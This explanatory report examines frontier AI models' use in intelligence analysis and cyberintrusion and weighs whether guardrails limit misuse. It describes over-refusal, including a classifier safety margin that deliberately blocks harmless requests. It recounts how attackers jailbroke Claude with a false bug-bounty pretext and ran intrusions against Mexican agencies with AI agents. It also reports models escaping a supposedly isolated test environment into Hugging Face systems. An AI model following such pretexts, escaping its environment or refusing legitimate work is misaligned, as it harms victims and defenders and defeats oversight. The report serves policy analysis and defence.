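# Frontier AI models in intelligence analysis and cyberattack, and whether guardrails can limit misuse

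## What the models do, how intrusions work and what guardrails are

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. People use them to write software, answer questions and work through large collections of documents. Intelligence analysts turn such collections into judgements that someone can act on, such as which of ten thousand messages matter, who the people in them are and what they are likely to do next. People who break into computer systems do similar work when they study a target and, later, when they have stolen more files than they can read. A model that sorts, summarises and ranks material for an analyst can do the same for an intruder.

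The companies that build these models try to prevent or stop their misuse with a range of measures, known collectively as guardrails. How much guardrails achieve is disputed.

### Frontier models and AI agents

No technical threshold defines "frontier AI". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses the term for models at the edge of capability in general or specialised fields, and for the agents and robots that developers build on them. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, an article on export controls and cyber security, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) use it more narrowly for the largest and most capable general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, SpaceXAI's Grok and Google's Gemini.

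Most people know these models as chatbots, which reply to messages with text and leave a person to decide what to do with it. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. It can run a program, read the result, change a file, search the web and choose its next step based on what it found. An agent framework is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and sequence of tasks. The same model can be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another.

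*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents by one property, their ability to act directly on the systems they connect to. The scale of their actions has grown. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, its most capable generally available model for technical work, describes engineering jobs that run for days, in which the model directs hundreds of subordinate agents and sometimes more than a thousand.

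An AI agent may do an attacker's work, whereas a chatbot only gives advice. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, therefore assesses the risk of "uplift", in which AI helps a human attacker, separately from the risk of "autonomy", in which AI runs the attack from start to finish.

### How people reach a model

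The simplest way to get access to the models is a consumer subscription. The basic paid plan costs $20 a month at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to their help pages (*What is ChatGPT Plus?* and *What is the Pro plan?*). Anthropic's plan includes a coding agent and lets users hand over tasks for the model to complete, according to the company's plan comparison. It does not include the top model, Fable 5.2. Pro subscribers pay extra for that model based on usage, and free accounts cannot use it (*Claude Fable models on your plan*). The cheapest individual plan that includes Fable 5.2 is Max, at $100 a month (*What is the Max plan?*). OpenAI sells heavier use at $100, $200 and $500 a month (*About ChatGPT Pro tiers*).

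Businesses and programmers more often use an API key, a secret code that lets their own software use a model and bills the use to an account. The price depends on the amount of text, measured in tokens. A token is a fragment of text that averages very roughly three-quarters of an English word. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. A million words of input would therefore cost about $11 before any charge for output, a small sum for an intelligence agency or a criminal group.

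The remaining route is to download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and alter outside the developer's control. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. The files may be free, but the largest models need far more computing power than a home computer has. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

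How people access a model determines who can intervene. Subscribers and API customers send their requests to computers run by the developer or its business partners, so the developer can check the requests, withhold answers and close accounts. Someone who runs a downloaded model on private hardware sends the developer nothing. The developer may have trained the model to decline harmful requests before releasing it, but the user can retrain it to comply.

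### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, together with what the intruder does there afterwards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe it as a chain of stages that runs from the search for a target to the attacker's final objective. Specialists divide the chain in different ways. A simple version has five links:

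- The intruder gathers information about possible targets, their systems, their staff and their weak points.
- The intruder enters, by gaining control of one computer or one account.
- From there the intruder explores the network, looking for other machines, further accounts and places where the organisation keeps valuable data.
- The intruder takes data, copying it to a place outside the organisation's control.
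- The intruder puts the access or the data to use, whether by extortion, sale, espionage or destruction.

Extortion often involves ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. A spy may prefer that the victim never notices anything.

These stages require different abilities. Entry can depend on technical knowledge of software flaws, whereas studying a target and using stolen files consist largely of reading and sorting, and are the stages most similar to an analyst's work. AI has already been used in most of these stages. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. The agent did most of the tactical work, from first surveying targets to sorting stolen data.

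Investigators who compare such cases need to use the same terms in the same way. SC Media, a trade publication, notes that inconsistent terms cause friction when security teams share findings or hand over incidents. The usual remedy is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE (2026) bases the entries on observations of real attacks and describes the catalogue as a common language for defenders. It separates tactics, which are an attacker's goals at a given point, from techniques, which are the ways of achieving them.

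MITRE's *Updates* (2026) documents the October 2026 edition, whose main section covers the networks of businesses and other organisations and lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques. Separate sections cover mobile phones and industrial control systems. The same edition added techniques that involve AI, and it listed an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among its recorded campaigns. Such an entry helps investigators describe what intruders did and recognise it elsewhere, but it is much harder to establish how much of it the intruders could have done without AI.

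### Dual use, uplift and guardrails

A capability is dual-use if it serves both lawful and harmful ends. The standard example in computer security is finding software flaws. A model that finds a flaw quickly helps an attacker exploit it and helps a defender repair it first, and both may have made the same request to find it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues see a dilemma for policymakers, since restrictions broad enough to stop attackers can also hamper defenders. One common form of this harm is over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

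Uplift generally means how much more a person can do with AI than with the other means available. If a model explains something that a search engine would have found in a minute, the uplift is close to nil, even if the explanation looks alarming. Researchers measure uplift by giving the same task to people with and without the model and comparing the results, often with ordinary internet access as the baseline. Uplift also depends on the person. A model may greatly improve a beginner's chances of success while only saving an expert a few hours, or it may help the expert more because only the expert knows what to ask for.

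Guardrails take several forms, and developers usually combine them:

- A refusal is a model's trained response of declining a request.
- A classifier is a separate automated check that flags or blocks harmful requests or answers.
- Account monitoring looks for signs of misuse across a customer's activity, and a ban closes the account.
- Verified access gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

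Fable 5.2 is a current product that combines these guardrails. When an automated check flags a request about cybersecurity, most Claude applications pass it to an older and less capable model, Opus 4.8. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Fable's use for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Security teams can apply to a verification programme for fuller access if the restrictions hinder their legitimate work. Anthropic says that without such measures, people could misuse the model to create "wide-reaching cyberattacks". Ordinary sign-up involves much less scrutiny than the verification programme. According to Anthropic, anyone in a supported location can open a free Claude account with an email address.

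### Whether a model can help, whether it will, and whether that changes the outcome

People discussing AI and cyberattack often treat three questions as one: whether a model can help an attacker, whether it will, and whether its help changes the outcome. Evidence on one can be of little use in answering the others.

In July 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the United States Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, whose results Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. One test used a simulated company network that a human expert would need about twenty hours to get through. The strongest closed models, whose developers keep the files private, completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten, and Kimi K3 completed it in one out of ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, so the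 scores are good evidence of ability but don't measure what a paying customer could do with the guardrails on.

Whether a model will help depends on those guardrails and on what the user tells it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the offensive tasks. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the operators got Anthropic's agent to help by falsely presenting the work as defensive security testing.

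The effect on outcomes is the hardest of the three to measure. A model may be able and willing to help someone who would have succeeded without it, or who fails even with it. The relevant measure for policy is marginal risk, the danger a model's release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI, but could not say whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. A rise in recorded attacks could come from AI, from better detection or from something unrelated.

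Woodward and Rogoyski, writing six months later, argue that the campaigns observed up to then exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI does not yet create access where an organisation's basic security is sound. On that view, AI mostly increases the volume of attacks, and basic security still determines whether they succeed. This may change, because basic security offers limited protection against flaws that nobody knows about. The same article describes a July 2026 incident, involving no criminal, in which OpenAI's models identified a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated test environment.

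### The dispute over guardrails

Those who favour relying on guardrails argue that they stop some attackers, slow others and give companies a chance to notice misuse and end it. Sceptics reply that serious attackers will get round guardrails or use models without them, while defenders still face refusals. Neither position follows simply from models being powerful or guardrails sometimes failing. The disagreement depends on four questions.

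- How much does AI help an attacker with little technical skill? If the answer is a great deal, even guardrails that stop only inexperienced users could prevent real harm. If AI mainly helps experts, guardrails face the people best equipped to get past them.
- Can a model recognise who is asking? An analyst, a defender and an intruder may send it the same files with the same instructions, and it usually has only their word for the purpose.
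- Do guardrails withstand persistence? A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its guardrails are meant to prevent, and a user whom the model refuses can try again, rephrase the request or break it into harmless-looking parts.
- Do blocked users go elsewhere? A ban that ends an attack does more good than one that sends the attacker to a rival service or an open-weight model, and how much more depends on how good the substitute is.

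## The same skills in lawful intelligence analysis and in intrusions

The overlap between an analyst's work and an intruder's is easiest to see in the separate tasks that each can hand to a model.

### What analysts use models for

Analysts usually receive material faster than they can read it, in several languages and incompatible formats. Models can help with four parts of this work.

The simplest of these skills is translation. A model can turn a foreign-language message into rough English in seconds, so an analyst who doesn't know the language can decide whether a human linguist should spend time on it. Models also summarise, reducing a long document or several hundred short ones to the names, places, dates and claims the analyst needs. They sometimes omit something important or add something the documents don't support, so a careful analyst checks the originals before relying on a summary.

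Linking records means working out that entries in separate files refer to the same person or thing. Someone may appear as a phone number in one database, a nickname in another and a home address in a third, and joining the three can reveal more than any one alone. Military buyers often call this data fusion.

Ranking leads means putting people, places or events in order of likely importance. The ranking strongly influences what happens next, because people start at the top of a list and may never reach the bottom.

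An intruder has a use for all four.

| Task | A government analyst | An intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Reads messages and publications in unfamiliar languages | Reads a foreign victim's files |
| Summary | Reduces a day's reporting to a briefing | Reduces a stolen server's contents to a page on what it holds |
| Linking records | Joins the phone numbers, names and addresses of one person | Matches newly stolen data against older leaks to identify people |
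| Ranking leads | Orders people, places and events by importance | Orders machines, accounts and files by what they are likely to yield |

In each row, the model performs the same operation on the data. A government analyst normally works under some legal authority, such as a statute or a warrant, and should be using lawfully collected material, while an intruder has no such authority and uses stolen material. Their purposes also differ. These differences lie outside the data, so a passenger list reads the same whether the airline handed it over under a court order or someone copied it from the airline's server.

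### Claude in the Maven Smart System

The most widely reported government deployment is the US military's Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a program for data fusion and decision support. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons in the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

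Claude reached Maven through a partnership between Anthropic and Palantir, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*. Claude and the other AI tools in Maven propose targets, rank them by strategic value and help choose a weapon for each, according to The Next Web (2026), which puts Palantir's Pentagon contract for the system at $1.3 billion. Finding and ranking targets is an analyst's work, but matching weapons to them moves from interpreting information to planning how to act on it.

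*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 by the end of the first month. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, although many people were working at once and planners may have prepared part of the list before the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. One of these officials, Steven Feldstein, a former deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory.

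Claude's part is much less clear. The title of Responsible Statecraft's article attributes the first day's strikes to Claude, but the figure of 1,000 covers everything the military hit with Maven's help, and Claude was one of several tools in that system. In June 2026 a senior Pentagon official said that the military had also used Grok, another frontier model, in the strikes, according to the Turkish newspaper report *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (Cumhuriyet, 2026). The public accounts don't show how many targets Claude first suggested, what material it read or how long people spent checking its work.

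These gaps matter most for the strike on a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war. Klare puts the dead at more than 170, mostly students, while The Next Web gives an estimate of 120 children. The New York Times, which Klare cites, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that the company did not know what role Claude had played. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. That month, according to Amnesty International USA, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had voted to restrict the defence secretary's travel funds until it did.

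Amodei's principle defines who is responsible for a strike, but it is little help in judging how much the model influenced the decision. If a model has ranked the targets and summarised the evidence, the person who approves a target is relying partly on the model's analysis. At Maven's pace, that person may also have had little time to check the model's work.

### The conditions developers set

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the developer of Grok, have signed contracts for the US government to use their models in military operations, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026). Anthropic's conditions became public through a dispute with the government, which it would not let use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. *Anthropic CEO Says Company Unaware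 of How Claude Was Used* reports that the Department of Defense wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes". In early March 2026, the department directed federal agencies to phase Claude out.

The military kept using Claude in the meantime. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), relaying a Washington Post report, said the Pentagon could find the tool hard to give up even as it cut ties with Anthropic. Responsible Statecraft also described Claude as still central to Maven despite the ban.

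The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who decides what a model may do. Under the Pentagon's formula, the law sets the limit and the government interprets it first. Anthropic wanted to add its own limits, which could rule out uses that government lawyers had approved. Unlike a refusal or a classifier, such limits depend on the customer keeping to an agreement. Amodei said of the military's use of Claude that "we don't have access", which suggests that Anthropic cannot check whether the military is keeping to it.

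Anthropic treats similar work as misuse when customers don't have such contracts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iran-linked user who had Claude help compile handbooks on US naval forces in the region, with recommendations for targeting them. The material was all public, including captions on military photographs, ship and aircraft transponder signals, and commercial satellite imagery. Anthropic banned the account and shared what it had learned with government authorities.

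Maven's work can also be described as gathering scattered facts about an enemy's forces, combining them and recommending targets. Anthropic permits one use and bans the other because of who the customer is and what the customer has agreed to, which a model could not determine from the documents alone.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used AI models from two companies to break into Mexican government systems and analyze what was there. The main account comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up that published its first findings in late February and a technical report on 10 April.

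Gambit's researchers found the breach while testing new ways to observe what hackers do online. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that they came across publicly accessible evidence of recent attacks, including long conversations between the attacker and Claude. Investigators usually have to reconstruct an intrusion from traces on the victim's machines, but here they could read the attacker's requests and the model's answers, which is why so much about this case is public.

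The attacker began by falsely telling Claude, in Spanish, that the work was part of a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to find and report flaws in its systems. The first target was the federal tax authority. Claude warned of malicious intent and objected when the instructions included deleting records of the activity, replying that in a legitimate bug bounty "you don't need to hide your actions". The attacker then changed approach and got past the guardrails. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that this took 40 minutes, according to Gambit's researchers.

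Claude continued to refuse some requests after that. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, wrote that throughout the campaign Claude questioned whether operations were legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to produce certain tools. The security company Trend Micro, which separately studied the same attacker, found that the model frequently refused when a request explicitly named a government body as the target. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* says that the attacker eventually overcame these refusals too, after repeated attempts under the same pretence of authorised testing.

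#### How the attacker divided the work

Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote activity on the victims' systems, according to Live Science. More than 1,000 prompts from the attacker led to more than 5,000 commands. The 75% figure doesn't measure how much of the attack's success was due to AI, because a few human decisions about where to go next can matter more than thousands of routine steps. Trend Micro found that the attacker supervised the agent and interrupted it when it went in the wrong direction.

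The attacker used the other model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to do an analyst's work. A program of 17,550 lines passed it data from 305 internal servers, which it turned into 2,597 structured reports. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said the reports identified which internal systems to attack next and which credentials to use. The attacker then gave the reports to Claude, so each round of analysis guided the next round of intrusion, much as an intelligence service uses what it has collected to decide what to collect next.

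Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial systems, helped Gambit examine one part of the breach and found the same division of work. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, draws on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The report describes Claude as the main technical executor and OpenAI's models as analysts that processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. It also mentions a program of about 17,000 lines, written entirely by Claude, that the attacker used after breaking in. Its length suggests that this is the program Live Science describes. If so, Claude wrote the software that supplied data to OpenAI's models.

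Dragos examined one part, an intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to survey it. Among the many machines there, Claude picked out a server that connected the office network to the equipment controlling water and drainage, and judged it a strategically significant target. Nobody had told Claude to look for industrial systems, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about them. Claude then researched the product, compiled likely passwords and ran a large automated attempt to log in, which failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

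Picking one important machine out of a large network is a ranking task. A consultant hired by the utility to find its weak points would have wanted the same answer and could have used it to protect the server.

#### How the developers replied

An Anthropic representative told reporters that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. The representative confirmed that the attacker had kept trying until a jailbreak worked, and said that Claude had still refused some demands during the campaign. Anthropic uses examples of malicious activity to improve its models, and said that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its latest, included probes that can disrupt misuse.

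OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts and thanked Gambit for contacting it. In a fuller statement, which TechCentral.ie prints, OpenAI described the campaign as using Anthropic's models. It said it had identified "other attempts" by the same attacker to violate its usage policies, and that its own models had refused to comply.

That is hard to reconcile with 2,597 reports. Gambit also said that the attacker had asked ChatGPT how to move through networks and how likely detection was. OpenAI may have meant only the requests that its systems had recognised as violations. A request for help with breaking in is comparatively easy to recognise, whereas a request to summarise a server's contents resembles ordinary office work. If that is the explanation, the models refused the requests that looked like hacking but analysed the stolen data, which made the hacking more effective. OpenAI's statement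 is not detailed enough to confirm this.

### How reliable the Mexican account is

Gambit's early and later figures differ. In February the company said that the activity began in December and lasted about a month. *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) listed the victims as ten government agencies and a financial institution. Live Science, which draws on the April report, gives the number of agencies as nine and says the campaign lasted two and a half months, ending in mid-February.

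The two periods may differ because Paganini's month refers to the use of Claude against the agencies, while the longer period covers the whole campaign. The reason ten agencies became nine is less clear, though TechCentral.ie was already reporting nine on 12 March. The April figures are better to use because they come from the fuller investigation. Trend Micro's count of six government bodies does not contradict them, because it covers only the nine days from 27 December to 4 January.

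The amount of stolen data is also easy to misread. The February figure of 150 gigabytes measures the size of the files, and the April report counts records by type:

- 195 million identities and detailed tax records
- 15.5 million vehicle registrations
- 3.6 million records of property owners, and a further 2.28 million property records

TechCentral.ie describes the 195 million as citizens, but Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants. The figure must refer to records, which could include duplicates and records of companies and dead people. Live Science also quotes the report as listing 295 civil records, such as births and marriages. That number is so small compared with the other figures that a word like "thousand" may be missing.

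SC Media reports that the tax authority and the national electoral institute, two of the supposed victims, dismissed the story. The institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state government of Jalisco said that only federal networks were affected. Mexican officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but it is unclear whether they meant this incident.

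Trend Micro's work is the strongest reason to believe that the breach happened. The company found a server that the attacker had left exposed, holding records of conversations with the AI agent, and matched the details to Gambit's account. Dragos's findings add technical detail but are less independent, because Dragos was working with Gambit on the same investigation. All this evidence comes from the attacker's side. It can show convincingly what someone told a model to do and what the model did, but it is less certain evidence of what each agency lost. The agencies are best placed to establish their losses, but they have little incentive to publicise them.

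Gambit had a commercial interest in the story, as it released its research while announcing that it was coming out of secrecy with $61 million from investors. Simpson said that "no amount of prevention investment" would have made the attack impossible, a conclusion that helps a company selling a new approach. The other investigators' findings do not support it. Trend Micro saw the attacker fail against some organisations because the AI agent could find no way through a well-secured network. Dragos found that the attacker relied on publicly documented techniques, and that the models helped by putting them to use quickly. Both companies also sell security, but their findings make the attack look less extraordinary.

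It is also uncertain whether one person was responsible. The first reports described a single unknown hacker. Live Science's account, based on the April report, refers to a small group, and Trend Micro refers to an "individual or group". Gambit did not name a culprit, but its researchers did not believe a foreign government was involved.

The security company CloudSEK later examined a server from a related campaign against Latin American governments and companies. It attributed that campaign with medium confidence to a group called Mexican Mafia, which had been claiming attacks on Mexican institutions since 2024. CloudSEK noted overlaps with the breach that Gambit described, but said nobody had attributed that breach to the group. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, followed what it considers the same campaign into June 2026 and refers throughout to several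 attackers. Neither company identified the person who typed the prompts in December, but their findings make it unwise to cite the case as proof of what one person can do with a subscription.

### Collection, search and dossiers

In the Mexico case, the analysis supported the intrusion. Anthropic's September 2026 report, which identifies each actor by number, describes cases in which analysis was a large part of the operation or all of it. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like, and the company could see only what customers did with Claude.

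GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, whose activity Anthropic describes as sustained espionage. At least two were undergraduates. Their system kept running while they were away. In it, thirteen AI agents worked on a schedule to find and download material from chosen websites, including public US military and government pages such as contract postings. A connected process summarised and scored each item and wrote it up in the style of an intelligence report. The digests then went to a portal for people to read.

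Governments, newspapers and investment firms also collect public documents and summarise them with software, and a digest of foreign defence contracts is a normal product of open-source intelligence, the analysis of published material. But the same operators were trying to break into computers. They targeted about fifty organisations, took bulk data about students from an education-technology company and retrieved citizens' names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. They kept lists of targets and stolen credentials between sessions so that a model could resume an intrusion where it had stopped. Anyone who saw only the digests would have had little reason to suspect the intrusions. Anthropic, which could see several kinds of work by the same people, banned their accounts.

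GTG-50029 was one French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026, using stolen API keys to access the models. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had gained internal access to at least 14. The stolen material included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform that contained people's political opinions.

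With Claude's help, the activist then built a search engine for identifying people connected to a political movement. The software took in data from many earlier leaks, put national identity numbers and telephone numbers into a common format, matched them against the newly stolen files, and ranked the results. It held tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and information from breaches of the justice system. The activist published it as a set of anonymous sites on the dark web, which ordinary browsers do not reach, and visitors could search the sites for people by name.

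Any police force or bank that wants to search its records by person needs software that does these things, and the programming is much the same. In this case, the software made the original thefts considerably worse. A leaked health database is harmful by itself, but few people would have the patience to search it. Once someone has joined it to a list of party members and added a search box, a stranger can find a particular person in seconds. Anthropic calls the case one of the clearest it has seen of AI-assisted software engineering applied to "a mass attack on privacy".

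Anthropic's surveillance chapter describes an operation, GTG-14020, that did the ordinary work of an intelligence agency without any reported break-in. A group of accounts used Claude to compile dossiers on religious figures across Asia, and Anthropic believes the accounts belonged to an operation aligned with the Chinese government. The subjects, some of them private citizens, included Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, members of the Tibetan administration in exile and people associated with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

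One operator ran four lines of work at once. Claude translated and summarised sources in several languages and formatted the results as Chinese documents that followed internal templates. Each template covered the person's activities relating to China, any scandals, and anything that could serve as leverage. The operator also collected birth dates, immigration dates, social-media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings. Daily digests accompanied the dossiers. Anthropic writes that the unit once had many teams of analysts, and that a single office now produced thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant.

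This case does not fit neatly into either column of the table. The operator seems to have worked largely from social media and other open sources, probably with a government's approval. The work was objectionable because its purpose was to find ways to put pressure on people because of their religion or politics. Anthropic, whose usage policy prohibits surveillance and profiling without consent, banned the accounts. The operator's templates contained explicit requests for leverage, but a request for a short biography of a cardinal, with recent public statements and known associates, could have come from the same operator or from a newspaper preparing an obituary.

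## The case that guardrails limit misuse

Anthropic banned the accounts used to compile dossiers on religious figures, but only after the operator had used Claude at scale. People who favour guardrails can still count that as a success, because the company found the operation, ended its access and learned from it. They argue that several imperfect measures together make misuse harder, slower and easier to notice, even though some harmful requests may still get through.

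Anthropic and OpenAI both make this argument and have a commercial interest in it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers and does not sell AI models, also makes a version of it.

### How each layer works

In August 2026, the AI governance research organisation GovAI published *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues. The review sorts current practice into five measures on three levels. Filtering the training data and the further training that follows shape the model itself. Monitoring and access control apply once people are using the model. The fifth measure, testing before release, blocks nothing by itself, but the results help a developer decide whether to release a model, on what conditions and with which safeguards. The review covers the evidence for each measure and its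 limitations.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives an example of the fifth measure. OpenAI concluded from tests that its Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections. It also planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

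#### Filtering the training data

If a developer filters documents on a dangerous subject out of a language model's training data before training, the model may never learn the subject. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model's weights. O'Brien points out in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that anyone who has the weights can recover that knowledge with some further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) therefore studied filtering as a protection for open-weight models, and found that it made them more resistant to tampering.

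However, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods could also serve censors, a model can still produce filtered-out information if someone trains it to or includes the material in the request. An AI agent with web access can find such material itself. In the Monterrey intrusion, Claude researched an unfamiliar industrial product before it tried to log in.

Filtering also suits cybersecurity less well than biology, the example O'Brien uses. Attack and defence draw on the same knowledge, and a model that had never read about software flaws would be bad at checking whether its own code was safe. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) similarly argues against relying on restricted knowledge alone, because cybersecurity touches almost every field. More precise filters may reduce the loss of useful knowledge. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026),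 a digest of research papers, reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents.

#### Refusal training

After a model has learned from its training text, the developer trains it further on how to respond to requests, including when to decline. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse or safely answer requests that are clearly for cyber abuse, while still helping with education and defence. A safe answer might explain in general terms how a type of attack works without supplying a program that carries it out.

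This layer is meant to stop people who ask openly for something harmful. It also stops some people who disguise the request. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI sets a stricter limit for accounts it considers higher risk, so the same question can get different answers for different customers. Without such information about the account, the model's response depends on the conversation, which the user partly controls.

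#### Classifiers on requests and answers

Classifiers are usually smaller AI systems than the models they check. Anthropic trained its early classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. Those classifiers judged requests and answers separately, which attackers exploited. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that checks each answer together with its request, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be clearly harmful as a reply to a particular request.

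In July 2026 Anthropic published its aims for the cybersecurity classifiers on its Fable 5 model. The classifiers divide requests into four groups. One includes penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to try to break into its own systems.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from security software, copying stolen data out of a victim's systems | Block |
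| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, turning a flaw into a working attack | Block until the company can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Identifying people or systems from public sources, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure programming, studying security logs, installing repairs | Allow |

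Anthropic deliberately blocks part of the low-risk group as a "safety margin". The classifier makes mistakes near its boundary, so the company moved the boundary to block some requests that are probably harmless. A user who gets slightly past it then reaches only routine material. The margin causes over-refusal, and Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The published groups mostly cover hacking. They have no entry for translating, summarising or ranking stolen files, and they class research on people using public sources as low risk. Classifiers built to this scheme would probably have had much to block in Claude's part of the Mexican breach and far less in GPT-4.1's.

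#### Checks on the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers that represent what it has processed so far. A probe is a simple classifier that checks those numbers for patterns associated with harmful content. It takes little extra computation because the model has already produced the numbers. Anthropic also considers it harder to fool, since an attacker can shape the model's words more easily than its internal state.

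In Anthropic's system, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check, which combines a probe with a classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to the second check instead of a refusal. The company's first generation of classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. The new system adds about 1%, and in a month of use it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic developed this approach mainly against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where harmless and harmful requests are easier to separate than in cybersecurity, so the refusal rate may not carry over. OpenAI added comparable checks for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6.

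#### Investigations, bans and shared warnings

Some misuse becomes visible only across many conversations. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes monitoring after the event as a second line of defence, in which the company compares activity on its service with outside intelligence to identify attackers or hijacked accounts. It can then take graduated steps, such as lowering an account's usage limit, making the user log in again, withdrawing sensitive capabilities or closing the account.

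Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated checks and human investigators found them. The number of different techniques attackers used was a weak indicator of how dangerous they were. Dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, but that group had built software that let Claude link the stages of an attack with little supervision. Anthropic has since extended its classifiers and probes, and is developing ways to detect this kind of long, unsupervised operation.

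A ban protects only the service that imposes it, so developers also exchange warnings. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit backed by leading AI companies, announced an agreement on sharing such information. OpenAI wants faster exchange because "no single lab will have the full picture". In the Mexican breach, for example, each company could see only what its own model did.

### Cost and delay

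In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that no single safety mechanism is a perfect defence and that making any model immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible. OpenAI says that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse without severely harming defenders. Both companies conclude that they should combine several layers of safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth. A safeguard that sometimes fails can still be worthwhile if bypassing it takes more effort than some attackers can or will make.

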